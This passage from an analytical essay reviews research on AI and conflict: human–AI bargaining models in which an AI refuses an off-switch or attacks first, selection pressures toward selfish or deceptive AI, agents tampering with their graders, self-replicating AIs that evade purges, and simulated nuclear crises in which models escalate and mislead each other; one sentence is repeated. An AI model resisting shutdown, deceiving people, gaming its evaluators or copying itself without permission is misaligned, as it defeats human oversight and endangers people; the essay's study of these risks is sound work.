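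This is much like a security dilemma, except that Liu and Widder doubt whether the fear was ever justified. The results are real even if it wasn't. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. The same week, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions again, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

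In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. In November, according to Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The channel could prevent some dangerous mistakes, such as one government taking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. But neither agreement limits how powerful either side's AI may become. Bessent said that the November agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead.

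Fearon's theory gives some reason to hope for more from talks. He thought it far-fetched that a few states would stay in the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt if coordination were their only problem, because they could talk to each other. *The Manhattan Trap* describes the race to superintelligence as a stag hunt, so on his view the two governments should be able to get out of it. But governments, like the AI companies, have a reason to praise restraint even if they intend to race, so talks would work better if each side could check what the other was doing.

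The contest over chips is fairly called an arms race, because each government's measures prompt the other's, but the evidence from early 2026 suggests that China is not sprinting to AGI. Fearon's model suggests that the danger of war is no smaller when only one side is racing. In the example above, B isn't racing, but it attacks because A is about to pull ahead. If only the United States is trying to build superintelligence, China is in B's position, and it has more reason to interfere the more it believes American companies' promises of a decisive lead.

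### Bargains between people and AI systems

The two sides in Fearon's model need not be states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the model to people and AI systems. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan around what others will do, and are about as powerful as people. Even without a government of their own, they could pool money and make decisions online, or fight a civil war inside an existing country.

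Suppose humans and AIs each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the resources in dispute. Each side can expect 40 out of 100 from the war, so any split that gives the AIs between 40 and 60 is better for both. Conflicting goals are therefore not enough to cause a war. Goldstein argues that war is still a serious risk, because humans and AIs would lack several things that help human enemies make deals.

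People and AIs might disagree badly about who would win. They have never fought, and nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its test scores. Many people may also refuse to see AI as a serious opponent. If people were certain of victory, they would demand at least 80. The AIs would still demand 40, so the two sides could not reach a deal.

The balance of power would probably also keep shifting. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as companies train them with more data and computing power, and they may come to improve themselves. In Fearon's terms, people would be the declining side, with a reason to attack before they became too weak. The AIs might anticipate this and attack first.

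Some of the most important bargains would shift power. Suppose people ask an AI to accept an off-switch that would reduce its chance of winning a war from 50 to 10 per cent. If it agreed, people could then expect 72 from a war, so they would have no reason to leave the AI more than 28. It can expect 40 by fighting now, so it refuses. People would have a similar reason to refuse an AI permission to improve itself. Finland faced this kind of problem in 1939, when Stalin wanted some small islands that he thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared he would use his stronger position to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon thinks both wanted to avoid.

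These problems can arise even if an AI doesn't hate anyone. An AI that is indifferent to people could still refuse to be switched off, and a hostile one might keep a bargain for years if it never stood to gain by breaking it. Training an AI to sound friendly would therefore not make it safe to bargain with. Developers could solve the problem by training it to want what people want, since there would then be less to bargain about, but Goldstein is concerned with what happens if they fail to do that.

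Goldstein also worries about how such a war would escalate. Human enemies sometimes limit their wars by sparing each other's civilians or stopping at a river. These limits tend to work when both sides have something similar to lose. An AI might have no civilians or cities for people to spare in return, and its data centres might stand in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities, for example by separating civilian from military AIs or by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica.

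### When a stronger party trades and when it takes

Goldstein proposes increasing trade between people and AI systems, as an alternative to predation, so that both would lose more by fighting. He refers to his work with Peter Salib on giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts.

Suppose people hold resources worth 100 to an AI. It could try to seize them at a cost of 10, with a 90 per cent chance of success, for an expected gain of 80. Attacking would end all trade with people. If trade is worth 5 a year to the AI for the next 20 years, it gets 100 by trading, which is better than attacking. If trade is worth only 2 a year, it gets 40 and does better by attacking. An AI that cares less about later years has more reason to attack.

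An AI could gain from trading with people even if it were better than them at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour the AI can either produce 100 units of research or repair 10 machines, while a person can either produce 1 unit of research or repair 1 machine. For each repair, the AI gives up 10 units of research and the person gives up only 1. If the AI gives a person 5 units of research for each repair, both gain.

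This gives the AI a reason to trade with people rather than ignore them, but not a reason to trade with them rather than replace them. If the land and energy that support one person could instead run a machine that repairs 50 things an hour, the AI would gain by taking that land and energy. An AI that can easily copy itself may also have no shortage of working hours. Trade protects people only as long as the AI gets more from trading with them than it would from taking their resources, minus what it would lose in a fight.

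Trade might also make power shift faster. An AI with property rights could save its earnings and spend them on more chips. The income that gives it a reason to keep the peace could later help it win a war, so people might reasonably hesitate to grant those rights unless something limited what it could do with the money.

### If winning costs nothing

All these bargains depend on the AI having something to lose by fighting. Suppose an AI is certain to win a war over resources worth 100, but would lose 10 in the fighting. It will accept any settlement that gives it at least 90, so people can keep up to 10. If it would lose only 1, people can keep at most 1, and if it would lose nothing, they have nothing to bargain with.

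Goldstein accepts this limit. He says strategic models do not apply to very unequal conflicts, such as those between humans and the ants whose hills they step on, and he confines his argument to AIs of roughly human power. Wrangham's account of chimpanzees has a similar implication, since they kill when an attack carries little risk to them. A very powerful AI might still spare people because it valued them or was unsure of winning easily, but then its values or doubts would be protecting them rather than the bargain.

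Fear could also lead an AI to attack. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that researchers have neglected the possibility that an AGI might see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Such an attack seems most likely while the two sides are fairly evenly matched. An AI that could win without losses would have little to fear from people, unless they might build another AI to oppose it.

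The prospect of such an AI could also undermine bargains made before it exists. If people expect an AI of roughly human power to become overwhelmingly strong within a few years, they know it may not keep the promises it makes now. That gives them a reason to attack while they still can, and gives the AI a reason to expect an attack. Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving themselves. This could keep the balance of power within the range where bargaining works, but the companies and governments now competing to build AI would first have to agree on a cap and keep to it.

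## Whether market selection makes AI systems selfish

Goldstein's bargains would be unnecessary if AI systems never developed goals that conflict with ours. Hendrycks argues that competition could give them such goals even if no developer wants them, because companies and governments will keep and copy whichever systems do best against their rivals. His critics mostly accept that some selection is under way but disagree with him about what it will favour.

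### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks expects companies and armed forces to adopt the most effective AI they can get and to let it make more decisions as it proves reliable, because those that hold back will lose to their competitors. A careful developer can build a well-behaved system, but if a careless developer's system wins more customers, others will copy that one. As a precedent, Hendrycks cites the shift away from programs like Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by following explicit rules that people could read. Modern systems learn from data in ways that even their makers only partly understand, and they displaced those programs because they could do more. This is good evidence that people will give up transparency for performance, but a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

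His next premise is that selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which he defines broadly as behaviour that helps a system spread, intentionally or not. Suppose one firm instructs its AI never to break the law, and a rival instructs its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI can do everything the law-abiding one can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. It may seldom do so, but it will earn more on average if it judges the risks well. An AI can also last longer by becoming so involved in a firm's daily work that nobody wants to switch it off.

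The definition of "selfish" makes the premise that market selection produces selfish AIs look stronger than it is. Any trait that selection favours helps its bearers to spread, so if "selfish" meant only this, the premise would be true by definition and would give no reason to worry. Guide dogs, for example, have spread because people want them. The premise is worrying only if AIs often spread by harming people, which is a claim about markets that could be false.

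Hendrycks also has to explain why AIs would not evolve to be kind to people, since evolution has produced plenty of kindness. Vampire bats, for instance, share blood with companions that have failed to feed. He reviews the mechanisms usually used to explain altruism and argues that most would fail to protect us or would even work against us. Animals may help others if they can expect a favour or a good reputation in return, but a far more capable AI might get little from people.

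Animals also help their relatives. Under a rule worked out by the biologist William Hamilton, a gene for helping spreads when rb > c, where r is how closely the two animals are related, b is the gain to the relative, and c is the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the gain must be more than twice the loss. An AI is unrelated to people, so no gain to us would be large enough, whereas two copies of the same model are as alike as identical twins.

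Groups of cooperators can defeat less cooperative groups, but a group of AIs might do better without people in it. Intelligent AIs might also reason their way to morality. Hendrycks points out that this would protect us only if moral truths exist, acting on them is good for people, and the AIs choose to do so. He puts more hope in rewarding good behaviour, building something like a conscience into AI systems, and institutions that let weaker parties band together against a stronger one.

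Kinship and reciprocity explain how altruism can arise when nobody chooses which animals breed. A sheepdog is not related to its shepherd, but it protects his sheep because people chose to breed dogs that did. If people choose which AI systems to keep, it therefore matters less that kinship and reciprocity fail to make those systems altruistic.

### The arithmetic of selection

George Price, who worked with Maynard Smith on animal contests, also found an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Hendrycks relies on it to extend natural selection beyond biology. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

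change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ x*(z′ − z)

Here z is the trait, such as how strictly an AI keeps to its constraints. Fitness, f, is how much people adopt the AI, and f̄ is the population's average fitness. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to be fitter and negative if they tend to be less fit. To calculate it, we take how far each variant is above or below average in relative fitness and in the trait, multiply the two, and average the results over the population.

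The last term covers changes between a variant and its successors, whether from copying errors or deliberate retraining. Here x* is a variant's share of the population after selection, z′ is the average value of the trait among its successors, and Σ denotes the sum over all variants.

Suppose three AI designs start out equally common, and customers prefer the ones with looser constraints:

| Degree to which the design keeps its constraints | Adoption rate | Share before | Share after |
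|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 33.3% | 40% |

Average constraint starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.433 in one round. The strictest design is 0.5 above average in constraint and 0.2 below average in adoption, and the loosest is the reverse. Multiplying the two differences for each of the three designs gives −0.1, 0 and −0.1. The average of these products is the covariance, about −0.067, which matches the fall in average constraint. After ten such rounds, average constraint would be about 0.08.

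Now suppose that after the first round developers retrain the loosest design, which has 40 per cent of the market, so that it keeps its constraints to degree 0.167. This adds 0.4 × 0.167, or about 0.067, to the average and cancels the fall. Developers would have to keep making such corrections as long as customers preferred looser designs. But if customers preferred trustworthy systems, so that the adoption rates were 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the average would rise to about 0.567 without any retraining.

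For his conclusion to follow, Hendrycks therefore needs customers to reward looser constraints and developers to correct for this too little.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar complaint in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, had not built a formal model. Cowen wanted the model to account for how people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and he doubted that most of us want ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to include contracts, since people can stop investing in an AI that shirks.

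Hendrycks's partial answer to this is that an AI can please people merely by appearing useful. An AI that knows more than the person judging it may do best by telling that person what they already believe. The difference between pleasing people and serving them matters most when they can't check the AI's work.

### Breeding AI

The most developed reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but regard those conditions as a bare minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, variation comes from small random changes, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents, and nobody chooses who reproduces. AI developers, by contrast, borrow from their rivals, redesign systems in large leaps,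 and have some idea of what a change will do. Above all, people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw.

Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domesticated animals. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek, and when a dog attacks someone, they often kill it or prevent it from breeding. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as the evolution of wolves does. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of showing that AI will undergo selection in this minimal sense and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Hendrycks discusses the distinction in an appendix, but sets it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich respond that it matters a great deal for predicting whether AIs will be selfish.

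A breeder can influence both terms of the Price equation by choosing which systems to copy and by retraining them. But the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that people have bred some dogs to fight and that an army could breed AI to kill, so a domesticated system is not necessarily safe.

In a market, many companies and customers influence which AI systems succeed, and none of them controls the overall result. Boudry and Friederich argue that this need not be dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers care about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements helped bankrupt the airline. But a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, whereas many AI failures could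 stay hidden or hurt people who aren't the AI company's customers.

Boudry and Friederich grant that AI has more uses than aircraft, and so more ways to fail, and that engineers understand it less well. But they point out that people bred animals and plants successfully for millennia without understanding genetics. One of their own examples gives Hendrycks some support, though. Breeding experiments sometimes produced poisonous potatoes because breeders could not see all the effects of what they were selecting.

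### The dispute over "evolvable AI"

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the evolutionary argument. Their paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They consider the ecosystem scenarios more dangerous but think breeding could also go wrong. Farmers have bred animals for traits that don't make them harder to control, but developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which may erode control, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

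Boudry responded in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only choose chess moves, while an AI agent that writes code and uses the internet has many more ways to get around a restriction.

However, an AI agent that writes code and uses the internet has many more ways to get around a restriction than a chess program, which can only choose chess moves.

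Müller and his co-authors also objected that nobody controls the copying of models that anyone can download. Even if a company selects for docility, some users will select for engagement or getting past filters. Boudry replied that dogs and crops had thousands of independent breeders too, and that people with different aims should produce different kinds of AI rather than one selfish kind. If some AIs became addictive, he argued, they would be like cigarettes, which are harmful because companies wanted profits, not because of blind evolution. He may be right about the cause, but that doesn't make cigarettes any less harmful to smokers.

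The exchange continued in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argued that people can judge complex AI systems only by how they behave, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure, but a billion uses would produce about 10,000 disasters. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepted that this limit on testing is probably real and carries some risk, but noted that dog breeders had worked under it too. However, breeders did not release identical dogs on the scale at which an AI system can be used.

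Boudry also argued that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because successful deception would not help it spread. This is plausible as a claim about what a model wants, but selection could still favor deception. If models that mislead customers sell better, developers have a reason to base later models on them, even if no model wants to spread.

### Training models to win an audience

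*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training AI to win people over makes it less honest. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

For each item a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a variation called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message. They used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing, and had GPT-4o look for misleading or harmful content. With text feedback, the results for misleading content were:

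| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. This happened even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful.

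The percentages in the paper's abstract sound more dramatic than these figures. The 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from two differently trained versions of Llama.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that training for popularity can make a model less honest, but weaker evidence that dishonesty made the messages popular. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more customers, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

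The simulated audience also could not check the messages, so a false claim could win at no risk. Real customers would find out that the watch case was not silicone, and some would return the watch. El and Zou did test the Llama sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). This confirms that the trained model was more persuasive to people, but not that they would keep buying from a seller who had misled them.

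### A trait that nobody paid for

El and Zou changed individual models through training. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) instead used a market to select which agents survived. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents tried to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

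Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, so it had to be right four times in five to break even. In the other, it paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of that of one of the five most profitable survivors.

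Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent where agents paid for mistakes, and fell from 37 to 10 per cent where they paid for tokens. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round, the initial average in the token market, lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents that answered without showing any working lasted longer, and one surviving prompt included the line "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from one original agent.

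The agents could not have planned this, because they did not know the payment rules, remember earlier rounds or learn whether their answers were right. Rewording the prompts does not explain the collapse either, because accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent when Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random instead, though this change was not statistically significant.

A market that pays full price for wrong answers is unrealistic, but many real buyers pay for computing and cannot easily check what they get. Accuracy fell in the token market, although nobody paid for inaccuracy, because Claude needs to write out its working to get such sums right, so selecting against writing also selected against accuracy. The people who set a market's prices can produce a harmful trait they never chose, as the potato breeders did. But the other market supports Boudry and Friederich, because selection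 made the agents more accurate when buyers penalised mistakes.

The outcome can also depend on the model. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which agents played a game of giving and the more successful half survived each generation. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. They also cite a 2026 study by Zonghao Ying and colleagues, in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents learned to win more contracts by misrepresenting what they could do.

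### When helping people helps an AI to spread

At least two formal models of the kind Cowen wanted appeared in 2026. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) is closer to his request. In its model, an aligned AI spends some of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed AI spends everything on copying itself. For aligned AIs to spread, people have to reward them in particular. Making people better off is not enough, because self-directed AIs also benefit from a thriving human population.

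Lo and Zhao suggest that people could influence this selection by choosing which AIs to restore after a failure. Copies of the same model share software and computers, so they can all fail together. Suppose that in an ordinary round a self-directed AI leaves two copies and an aligned one leaves 1.6 on average. In one round out of ten, every AI fails, and people restore only the aligned ones. A lineage that is always self-directed dies out at the first failure, while one that is always aligned grows about 69-fold in ten rounds. A lineage in which half the copies are self-directed and half are aligned in every round grows about 99-fold, so selection favours a mixture.

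This protection depends on people knowing which AIs have helped them. In the same example, if they mistakenly restored more than about 36 per cent of the self-directed copies, selection would favour no alignment at all. An AI lineage that could restore its own copies would also have less to gain from helping people.

People may have little incentive to be so discriminating. Checking how an AI has behaved takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so each person does better by leaving it to others. The number of AIs may also outgrow people's capacity to restore them. Lo and Zhao find that even if selection continues to favour some alignment, that alignment may not be enough for people to survive.

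Punishing self-directed AIs can backfire if people cannot judge them accurately. Weak penalties change little, while very strong ones can favour AIs that only appear to comply or that evade control. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Market selection may not have produced that behaviour, but a developer that kept the highest-scoring agents without noticing how they got their scores would be selecting for it.

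### If AIs choose or design their successors

The comparison with domestication holds only while people control which AIs reproduce. People could give up some of that control without any AI escaping. For example, if a company let an AI agent choose which models to buy for each job, selection would depend on what that agent could measure and what it preferred. If it preferred models like itself, its biases could grow stronger with each generation.

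Some research systems already automate part of the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Müller and his co-authors see such systems as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people still choose the tests, and so decide what counts as success.

Harris models a more advanced stage, in which AIs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets. A new design may have little in common with its parent, so the last term of the Price equation can outweigh the covariance, and fitness need not increase. The long-run outcome depends on how well an AI's whole line of descendants does. Suppose one lineage doubles every generation, while another alternately triples and stays the same size. The second starts faster, but after ten generations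 it has grown 243-fold, while the first has grown 1,024-fold.

Harris shows that fitness will approach the highest level the AIs can reach if there is an upper limit on fitness and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of faithful copies. Higher fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. If an AI can gain computing power both by being useful and by fooling its human judges, selection will favour doing both. Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement. The agents at OpenAI that tampered with their grading system show that a test also has to be secure.

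Boudry and Friederich argue that selection would not be blind if AIs designed their successors, because they would plan the changes. That may be true, but the comparison with domestication is reassuring because people did the breeding. If AIs took over that role, they could direct the process carefully and it still might not serve us.

Humans would have the least control over selection if AIs copied themselves without permission, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. They agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting, or copied themselves onto other computers by exploiting security flaws. They say this replication is not yet a result of evolution but could allow evolution to begin.

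Trying to destroy such AIs could make the survivors harder to find, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one copy in a thousand is good at hiding, and each purge destroys 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. The hidden copies would make up about 5 per cent of the survivors after one purge and 71 per cent after two.

Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, but he expects a long contest like that between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping to hunt down the feral ones. But ordinary computer viruses cannot plan, so their record may be a poor guide to what a capable AI would do. Boudry and his opponents agree on banning the release of self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators will need measurable thresholds to tell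 when a system has become able to evolve, and propose including these in existing risk assessments.

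## What AI models learn from the human record of conflict

A language model could behave aggressively even if no market rewarded aggression, because it learns from human writing. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text. To predict a ransom note or a general's memoirs well, the model has to learn how people threaten, bargain and justify revenge. It also learns how they apologise, mediate and agree to ceasefires.

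AI models learn about conflict from what people wrote, which can differ a good deal from what people did. People write little about borders where nothing happens. Strategists, however, have written many books about how a state might use a nuclear weapon, though no state has used one in war since 1945. A model trained on this writing might therefore treat a nuclear strike as more ordinary than any government has.

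After a model has learned from human writing, developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people rate the model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This changes which patterns the model usually shows, but a prompt may still bring out the others. So when a model escalates a simulated crisis, the cause could be the original writing, the later training or the prompt.

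### A nuclear crisis between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play two-player games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. All three models have since been superseded. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

One state had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal (what it said it would do) and an action (what it did). Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but showed the models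 only a description of each action. The side with the higher-valued action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game.

The results made alarming headlines. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved conceding or withdrawing.

### What counted as nuclear use

Payne sorts nuclear actions into four levels by their value. The table shows how often each model reached each level, counting both sides when a model played itself:

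| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Signalling can mean only announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. At least one side signalled in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent of games. The figure for tactical use is also 95 per cent, so the two are easy to confuse.

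The tactical figure of 95 per cent may be too high, because it counts every action worth 450 or more, including two that do not involve firing a weapon. These are targeting major cities and demanding surrender (850), and preparing a strike and giving a last warning (950). A model that went straight to threatening cities would therefore count as having used a tactical weapon. Payne reports three strategic threats made before either side had crossed the nuclear threshold. If those came in three different games and nobody fired a weapon later in any of them, the share of games with nuclear use would fall to 81 per cent, which is still very high.

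Accidents also inflate the counts. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Such replacements happened in 18 of the 21 games. If a model chose to threaten the enemy's forces, the simulation could fire a tactical weapon instead, because that was the next step up.

The effect is clearest at the top level of escalation. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of a game whose prompt included a warning of an imminent enemy strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. In one of those games, it chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the simulation turned them into an attack on cities. According to some of the paper's footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose strategic war, but the main text makes clear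 that it did not.

After an accident, only the side responsible knew that its action had been unintended. No model told its opponent, although each was prompted to consider doing so. In a real crisis, failing to tell the opponent could be as dangerous as the accident itself.

### Why no model gave ground

The models made no concessions in about 650 choices. Their most conciliatory choice, made 45 times, was to return all forces to their starting positions. Payne calls this absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they regard any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

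The rules of the game offer a simpler explanation. In Fearon's account of war, both sides can gain from a settlement because fighting destroys things they value. The score in Payne's game is zero-sum, so one side's gain in territory is always the other's loss. Fighting wears down both armies, but dead civilians do not affect the score. A player that offered a ceasefire while its opponent attacked would lose territory and get nothing in return, so a person who wanted to win would avoid concessions too.

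The prompts pushed in the same direction, so it isn't surprising that the models considered using nuclear weapons. In one scenario, allies were watching and would defect if the leader backed down. In another, success required decisive nuclear action before the enemy could finish preparing. A third prompt noted the taboo against nuclear weapons but added that "all options must be considered" because the nation faced annihilation.

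But the rules and prompts can't fully explain the models' behaviour, because different models responded to them differently. In the scenario where allies were watching, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, and neither gained much territory. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game escalated to a strategic threat and ended in 16 turns. So mutual restraint was possible under Payne's rules, and some models were much more inclined towards it than others.

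### Signals that did not match actions

Payne also argues that the models deceived one another. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when it acted at a low level. But 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. He interprets this as a deliberate strategy to build trust while little was at stake and exploit it later.

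This may partly result from how he sorted the actions. An action near the top of the ladder has few signals above it and many below, so even a player who signaled carelessly would often seem to exceed its signals there. It is also unclear whether the signals could have deceived anyone. According to one appendix, a model saw its opponent's signal only on the following turn, together with the action, but another appendix describes signals as a way to communicate within a turn. If the first is right, a false signal could change a model's reputation but could not hide its current move.

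Still, some of the private reasoning sounds like deliberate manipulation, such as Gemini's description of its own unpredictability as a strategic asset. The idea may have come from the prompt, which described the second state's leader as unpredictable and said he decided "with bravado". But each model played both leaders, and Payne found that its style changed little between the two roles, which suggests that the description was not the whole cause.

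### The effect of a deadline

In nine of the games, the scenario set no deadline and play could last up to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one.

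GPT-5.2's opponents had come to predict restraint from it. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats just before GPT-5.2 made the choices that ended in strategic war.

A deadline gives a losing player good reason to gamble. On the last turn, doing nothing means losing, and the opponent has no later turn in which to retaliate. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 reasoned this way before it fired a tactical weapon and won.

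But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including an imminent nuclear strike and a plot to overthrow the government, while the games without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even when told in the prompt that survival depended on striking first. This suggests that the deadline itself mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

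Payne hypothesizes that RLHF taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this training. Even then, the model tried to spare civilians and never chose the highest level of escalation. His hypothesis is plausible, but as he says, nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. GPT-5.2 might differ from the other models for another reason, such as its original training data.

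### Are the strategists to blame?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to calling such experiments wargames. They argue that wargames are meant to study how people make judgements under pressure, and that a game between models provides data only about models. This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict what a president would do, but it does not affect their use here, since the question is what the models have learned.

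Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the text models learn from. Strategists have also written much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Panda and Reddie therefore urge their colleagues to write more about restraint, partly so that future models can learn from it.

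If Panda and Reddie are right, this is a clear case of carry-over, though the models have inherited how people write about war rather than how they wage it. But Panda and Reddie offer this only as a plausible explanation, and it doesn't easily account for the behavior of GPT-5.2, which was presumably trained on the same classics as its opponents. They also cite Payne's hypothesis about RLHF as an explanation of why models escalate, when he proposed it to explain why one of them held back.

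There is better evidence that models draw on what people have written about particular countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) gave eight models scenarios written by experts and tested the effect of changing only the name of the country the model was advising. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Since nothing else in the scenario changed, the difference must come from associations the models already had with each country.

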